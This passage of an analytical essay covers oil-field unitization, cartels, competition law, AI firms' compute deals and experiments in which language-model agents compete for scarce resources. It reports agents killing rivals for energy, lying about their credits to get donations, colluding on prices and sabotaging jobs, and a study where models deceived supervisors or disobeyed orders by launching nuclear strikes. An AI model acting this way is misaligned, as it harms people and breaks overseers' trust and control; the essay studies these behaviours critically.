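| Texas | After drilling, every company must agree | 20% |

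Agreement is easier before drilling because nobody knows which leases hold the most oil yet. On older federal fields, where firms drilled before negotiating, talks broke down as they did in Texas. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* reports a laboratory experiment modeled on these negotiations that also links imperfect information to contract failure.

A government could have imposed the better rule everywhere, but the companies that blocked private agreements also lobbied against laws that would have overruled them. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* accepts that the political influence of large and small companies explains part of the difference between Oklahoma and Texas, but argues that land ownership patterns mattered too.

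Some companies settled for production quotas, which are easier to adjust. At the Yates field in Texas, where a few companies held most of the wells, they agreed within two months on quotas based on acreage. In fields with many small companies, large ones had to win them over with quotas based on the number of wells, which led companies to drill more.

In early 1931, the East Texas oil field had 147 companies and no private agreement to limit output. According to Libecap and Wiggins, limits worked only when troops occupied the field that year and again under federal controls in 1933. Governor Ross Sterling, who sent the troops, had helped found Humble Oil, one of the large companies that wanted production cut. Federal courts later ruled against the military's limits.

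### Cartels and patent pools

A quota that saves oil also raises its price, so customers may see what producers consider conservation as a conspiracy. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices, limit output or divide up customers. Where cartels are illegal, courts won't punish a member for breaking the agreement, so cartels give some idea of how well firms can keep agreements they have to enforce themselves.

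*What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that the average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating ended some, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the deal when conditions changed were bigger problems. Their later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that international cartels lasted longer if they had planned how to compensate members when demand shifted. Those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse.

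AI could help a cartel watch its members and renegotiate every day, and in experiments AI agents have already learned to keep prices high. But fast growth would bring the new competitors and sudden changes that break cartels up.

Patent pools are agreements to share patents, and some have ended expensive disputes. In the 1850s American sewing machine makers sued one another because each owned patents that the others needed. In 1856 Singer, two other manufacturers and the inventor Elias Howe combined their patents and licensed them to the whole industry for a fee. In 1917 the US government, which needed planes for the First World War, pressed aircraft makers into a similar pool, ending a long dispute between the Wright and Curtiss companies.

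Patents are easier to share than oil because anyone can read them, and using an invention doesn't use it up. Each patent holder could also block the others, so all needed a deal. But a pool can harm outsiders. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser, in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (2010), found that the sewing machine pool was followed by less patenting and slower technical improvement, and that companies outside it faced a greater risk of lawsuits.

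### What competition law forbids

Competition law tries to stop harmful cooperation without banning all cooperation. In the United States, competitors that agree to fix prices, rig bids, limit output or divide up customers break the law whatever their reasons, and their managers can go to prison. Courts judge most other agreements, such as joint research, by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. The law also forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals, and lets the government challenge mergers that would reduce competition. The European Union has similar rules.

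Competition law can apply to agreements about technology as well as prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Safety is not an automatic defense either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

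Legal rules sometimes prevent useful agreements. Libecap and Wiggins note that unitization, in which firms run a shared oil field as a single operation, would have saved oil but was effectively illegal in Texas until 1949 because of competition law.

### How AI companies share chips and power

Today's leading AI companies compete for customers while supplying and investing in each other. In November 2025 Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, also owns part of Anthropic and agreed in October 2025 to supply it with up to a million AI chips. OpenAI began renting computing power from Google the same year. In February 2026 Amazon,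 another large investor in Anthropic, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

These deals make sense because a data center costs billions of dollars whether or not anyone uses it. If Google refused to rent to a rival, the rival could probably go elsewhere, and Google would lose the income without stopping it. A firm that owns shares in a rival also profits if the rival wins.

Companies are less willing to supply others when they are short of resources themselves. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic had too little computing power for all its customers.

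Other disputes have gone to regulators, courts and legislators:

- **Power.** Amazon wanted a data center beside a Pennsylvania nuclear plant to take more electricity directly from the plant. Two utilities objected that other customers would bear the cost of the grid, and the federal regulator rejected the plan in 2024 and again in April 2025. Two months later Amazon and the plant's owner announced a larger deal that would deliver the power through the grid.
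- **Sites.** In August 2025 a Virginia judge threw out the rezoning of about 2,100 acres for data centers after residents sued.
- **Chips.** Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill in 2025 that would have let American buyers purchase scarce AI chips before Chinese ones could. Nvidia, which wanted to sell to both, opposed it.

Nobody used force in any of these disputes, and the losers could legally try again. But lawful deals can reduce competition. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

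### The proposal to limit AI capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposed measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

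Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The reply included Anthropic's own perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate, but Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

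This last objection describes a problem like one in the oil fields, where quotas based on wells led companies to drill more wells. A limit on one measure of AI would likewise encourage companies to improve whatever the limit left out. The oil record suggests two other problems. Small producers had reason to pump more when large ones cut back, and AI developers outside an agreement could use a pause to catch up. Companies also know more about their own unreleased models than their rivals do, although publishing figures, as Anthropic did, reduces that problem.

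Competition law could be another obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back their products are limiting what customers can buy. An agreement could also protect the current leaders if newcomers found its safety requirements too expensive to meet. Companies could lawfully avoid this problem by asking the government to set the limits itself. The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to shield some voluntary agreements from competition law, which would let officials supervise them.

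### If firms had their own means of force

All these arrangements depend on courts that can enforce agreements. If firms had their own armed drones and no state could restrain them, a company that rented computing power from a rival would give that rival control of its business, because the rival could copy its models or switch them off. Shares would also be worth little if nobody could enforce a shareholder's rights. Companies would have reason to build and defend their own data centers and power plants, even at a higher cost.

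The defense could be very expensive. In the earlier contest formula, with decisiveness of 1, two equal rivals together spend half the value of a prize on arms. With n equal rivals, the total is (n − 1) ÷ n of the prize, so ten would together spend 90% of it. Firms could save most of this money by agreeing on who owns what, as the miners did, and a few equally strong firms might reach such an agreement. Owners too weak to affect the outcome of a fight would have little say in it.

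A single company is unlikely to reach this position soon, because a government can cut off the electricity, banking and chips it depends on and arrest its staff. The trading companies got their power from governments that were too weak to act overseas themselves, and they lost it as those governments grew stronger. AI could reverse that process if a company controlled military systems that its government couldn't match or do without.

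A company can rely on its government's power instead of having its own army. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, two years after Iran had nationalized a British oil company, although American fears of communism also played a part. The following year a group of Western oil companies took over operating Iran's oil industry, and the US government assured the American members that joining would not break competition law.

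## What AI agents do in experiments with scarce resources

The historical record of states and firms reflects human decisions, and AI systems may decide differently. Researchers have therefore tested AI agents in simulated worlds where food, energy or money runs short. The early experiments used agents that start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had two agents collect apples in a game called Gathering. An agent could also fire a beam that removed its rival from the game for a while, which earned nothing in itself but left more apples for the shooter. Agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly. In 2022 another DeepMind team, Michael Johanson and colleagues, let agents swap apples for bananas. The agents learned to barter at prices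 that followed supply and demand, and some carried fruit from places where its price was low to places where it was high. Neither experiment could show whether agents would prefer force or trade, because each allowed only one of them.

More recent experiments use large language models, which have already learned from a great deal of human writing about conflict and cooperation.

### Two agents and no food

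Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could collect energy, give it away, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions gave them no goal. When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and many shared, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes also attacked.

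A harsher test put two agents side by side, each with 20 units of energy, in an environment with no more energy to collect. In some trials the instructions included one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack, called a game | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
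| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The sharing column is for trials without the extra sentence.)

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spread of the results fits exactly six trials per model. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials. With so few trials, its true attack rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. If the word "game" made no difference, a gap as large as five attacks versus one would still occur about 8% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the other models rarely attack, since the five that never did had 30 trials in total.

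The rules made attacking unusually attractive. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 turns, while one that killed the other immediately could last about 40. Attacking used no resources and always worked, whereas in the standard contest function the outcome depends on the resources each side puts into arms. The agents also had nothing to produce together and no reason to keep each other alive.

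Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, but another of their experiments makes this doubtful. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of lethal poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed in every trial, even though it had killed for energy in half of the earlier energy trials, so it didn't value survival consistently. A simpler explanation is that the model did what seemed to fit its instructions each time. The instructions in the energy trials said that agents could "attack and kill" others to get energy. Other wordings, such as "attack and eliminate", gave similar results, but they still mentioned attacking as an option.

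### Towns where agents can pay or steal

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation, built by the company Emergence AI, that includes both trade and force. It ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models.

Agents must spend credits to recharge their energy, and they die if it reaches zero. Each starts with 3 credits and earns more by presenting its work to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants. Agents can also pay each other, or steal up to 10 credits from anyone nearby. Theft and violence are illegal under the instructions, and agents can pass new laws or punish each other if 70% agree.

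The table combines the paper's figures with crime totals from *Emergence World*, a post on Emergence AI's website. The crimes counted are punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Credits given to others, per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 1.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | not reported |
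| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 4.44 |

Crime and survival were only loosely related. All the agents in the Grok town died in about four days amid constant fighting, but those in the GPT-5-mini town also died within a week because they neglected to recharge. The Gemini town had the most crime and lost nobody. The mixed town had by far the most voluntary payments and the second most crime. Among states, too, heavy trade and preparation for war have often gone together.

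Most of the violence wasn't about resources. The paper's breakdown of crimes in the mixed town adds up to 237 rather than 352, and only 24 of them were thefts. The rest were 55 arsons and a larger number of assaults or threats, none of which gave the attacker any credits. The designers had given agents other reasons for violence. Each agent had to keep up its "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, while adding that violence was criminal. Some roles also encouraged conflict. The intelligence specialist was told to take what it could, and the resource strategist was told to build loyalty or destabilize rivals.

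The agents' roles don't fully explain the crimes, because agents in the Claude town had the same instructions and committed none. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while the third, whose role was to manufacture conflict, committed three.

Emergence AI concludes that safe agents can pick up unsafe habits from their neighbors, since Claude agents committed crimes only in the mixed town. The evidence is one Claude agent, Kade, which committed three offenses in 4,122 actions. After a Gemini agent burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened the arsonist and stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation than a new habit, and retaliation can help deter attacks if others expect it.

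The influence may have been stronger in the other direction. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. This comparison is rough because the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three particular roles. Akkil and colleagues also suggest that crime there may have leveled off because the agents began to restrain each other, but a more obvious reason is that seven of the ten agents died.

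Agents without weapons could still cheat. In the Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none, when it still had some in its account. That was more than in any other town, although one lie told to five neighbors counts as five cases. The agents used private information to get a better deal, as a state does when it exaggerates its strength in a negotiation.

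Bargains between agents usually failed. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times, but across all the towns only two vote trades succeeded, and no bribes did. Nothing in the simulation made agents keep their promises, and deals failed when the payment never arrived, the other agent voted the wrong way, or the money was returned.

The company ran each town several times and reports that the general outcomes were consistent, but the figures come from one run per town. It also used the cheaper versions of most models, so the results don't show how the AI developers' best systems compare.

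### When sabotage doesn't pay

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models act as agents that start with a stock of energy and lose some with every word they generate. For the same amount of text, a model more than twice the size of another loses 1.5 times as much. On each of 30 days, the agents can choose from 12 jobs, which are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy. If several agents solve the same question, they split the reward. An agent can instead use its turn to donate energy, which is the only way to revive an agent that has run out.

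Every version ran five times with each of two goals. Agents told to maximize their own energy never donated in the standard version. The three smallest models survived all 30 days, and the two larger ones ran out of energy. Agents told to maximize the group's total gave generously, mainly to revive the larger models. This worked against their goal, because the largest model regained only about 36 units of energy for every 100 it used. Some donors ran out of energy, and no agent gained as much as it used. Willingness to share therefore didn't create gains from trade, because the energy went to the agents that used it least efficiently.

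Cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 did not lead to a struggle. The three smallest models still survived every run in which each model acted only in its own interest, partly because they spent less energy choosing a job.

In another version, agents could pay 10 units to make a job worthless for whoever attempted it. Only one of the five models did this, four times across all the runs. But sabotage used up the agent's turn and gained it nothing, and there were more than enough jobs to go around. Hansen and colleagues didn't combine sabotage with the shortage of jobs, so the experiment shows that these agents seldom harm others for no gain, but not what they would do if they stood to gain. The agents did give self-serving advice, which cost less than sabotage. When competing, they more often steered several rivals toward the same job, where the rivals would have to split the reward.

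### Sharing a fishery

Agents can also ruin a resource without attacking anyone. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules for the lake, which holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, the agents take as much as they want, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100 units. If fewer than 5 units remain, the stock collapses.

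If five agents each take 10 from a lake stocked with 100, the remaining 50 doubles back to 100, so each agent gets 120 over 12 rounds. If each takes 20 in the first round, the lake is empty and each ends up with 20. If one agent took 60 while the others took 10 each, the lake would also be empty, and even the agent that took the most would finish with 60 instead of 120.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the most successful kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models couldn't work out the long-term effects of a catch. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when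 they would have lost nothing by doing so.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) describes a version in which five agents govern themselves. They choose their catch, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for overfishing, move fish from one agent to another or expel a member. In the hardest setting, the lake can't feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws to expel someone, including laws that would have saved the rest, but almost never passed them. The experimenters could also steer how willing agents were to make such sacrifices. The agents' reluctance to expel a member is reassuring in one way, but it also meant they failed to agree on how to divide scarce fish. Two states in that position might end up fighting over the resource.

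All the agents in the original GovSim have equal rights to the fish, and none can drive the others off the lake. So the simulation is a better model of companies pumping from the same oil field than of a strong state next to a weak one.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

AI agents have cooperated better as sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for competing products over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. Profits rose about 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn when there were two sellers, and a little over half of the way when there were four.

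The programs had learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then raised their prices again over the next several rounds. The program that cut first therefore made a short gain followed by a longer loss.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level without special training. Agents charged less when their instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales, but their prices were still above the competitive level.

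High prices are easier to sustain than peace because a price war punishes undercutting without destroying either seller, and both can return to high profits afterward. By contrast, a state that loses its mines in a surprise attack may have no means left to retaliate. Human cartels often collapse when new competitors arrive, and the programs' smaller gains with four sellers suggest that they face a similar problem. Still, a few mining firms with similar AI could keep ore expensive without making an agreement that a court could find.

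### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how agents respond to the temptation to strike first. In each round, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The instructions rank the outcomes but assign them no numbers. Attacking a passive opponent is best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Salib and Goldstein's model of conflict uses the same ranking.

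GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played every version 20 times against copies of themselves, for a total of 320 games.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents that don't know how long the game lasts | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents told that there are exactly 10 rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 43% |

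With a third agent, the share of agents that attacked rose from 49% to 62%, so they seem to have trusted each other less. A third agent would lead to more wars even without this rise, because any one agent can start a war.

Cooperation breaks down when agents know the number of rounds, because they can reason backward from the last one. In round 10, neither agent has future cooperation to protect, so both should attack. Since each expects an attack in round 10 anyway, neither has anything to lose by attacking in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Several agents wrote out this argument before attacking. A state that expects AI to make its rival no longer useful to it by a certain date could reason the same way.

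Merely learning that they could talk seems to have made some agents expect cooperation. When agents could send messages, first-round wars fell from 51 to 33 out of 80, even though they could read each other's messages only in later rounds. Nearly all the wars began in round 1, so the timing suggests an explanation other than the signaling and trust that Chupilkin credits.

Across all versions of the game, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 33% of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked when there were only two players and no known end, but all of its games ended in war when the game had a known length of 10 rounds.

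The game leaves out much of what restrains states. Agents can't tell whether peace is worth nearly as much as a successful attack or only slightly more than mutual destruction. The game also has only one round, so an attacker never faces retaliation afterward.

### Simulated crises between states

Other researchers have asked models to play governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, choose actions over 14 days. The nations could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, and launch cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models Rivera and colleagues tested showed statistically significant early escalation. It also describes a 2025 study in which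 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Some of the models deceived their supervisors or disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't prevent this.

Some arms control agreements would still be enforceable if governments used such models in military decisions, although the 2026 paper concludes that none would be. Inspectors could count missiles and data centers as before, and a government could refuse to connect a model to its weapons. The more immediate danger is that officials short of time in a crisis will follow advice that favors escalation.

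It is hard to tell how strong that leaning is in real use. Fiction and history books dwell on crises that went wrong, so a model asked to play a government in a tense scenario may produce events typical of those stories. The simulations would be more informative if experienced officials played the same scenarios under the same rules.

### What carries over to states and firms

The attack rates are weak evidence of how often AI-driven states would fight, because they depend largely on the rules the designers set. Agents killed most readily where they lost nothing by killing and were certain to succeed, and they hardly ever used sabotage where it gained them nothing. Small changes in wording also had large effects. Most of the models are out of date, and newer ones may be more cautious or better at spotting an advantage.

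Comparisons between versions of the same game are more useful. War became more likely in Chupilkin's games when the models knew when the game would end or faced more rivals. Both results match what theories of conflict predict, although the models may have learned those theories from textbooks.

Claude models attacked least in the energy trials, the simulated towns and Chupilkin's games. Three separate teams designed these experiments, so one odd prompt is unlikely to explain the pattern, which suggests that a company's training affects how readily its models use force. But a defense ministry might not want that restraint and could choose a more aggressive model or train its own, so commercial chatbots are a poor guide to how a military's AI would behave.

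None of these experiments varies the quantities that matter most in the economic models, such as the cost of arming, the damage from fighting and the value of a partner's trade. A better test would let agents mine, manufacture, trade and build weapons, and would raise the value of trade while keeping everything else the same. If the agents kept attacking when peaceful trade was clearly worth more to them, that would be a reason to doubt that AI-driven actors would choose agreement just because it was in their interest.
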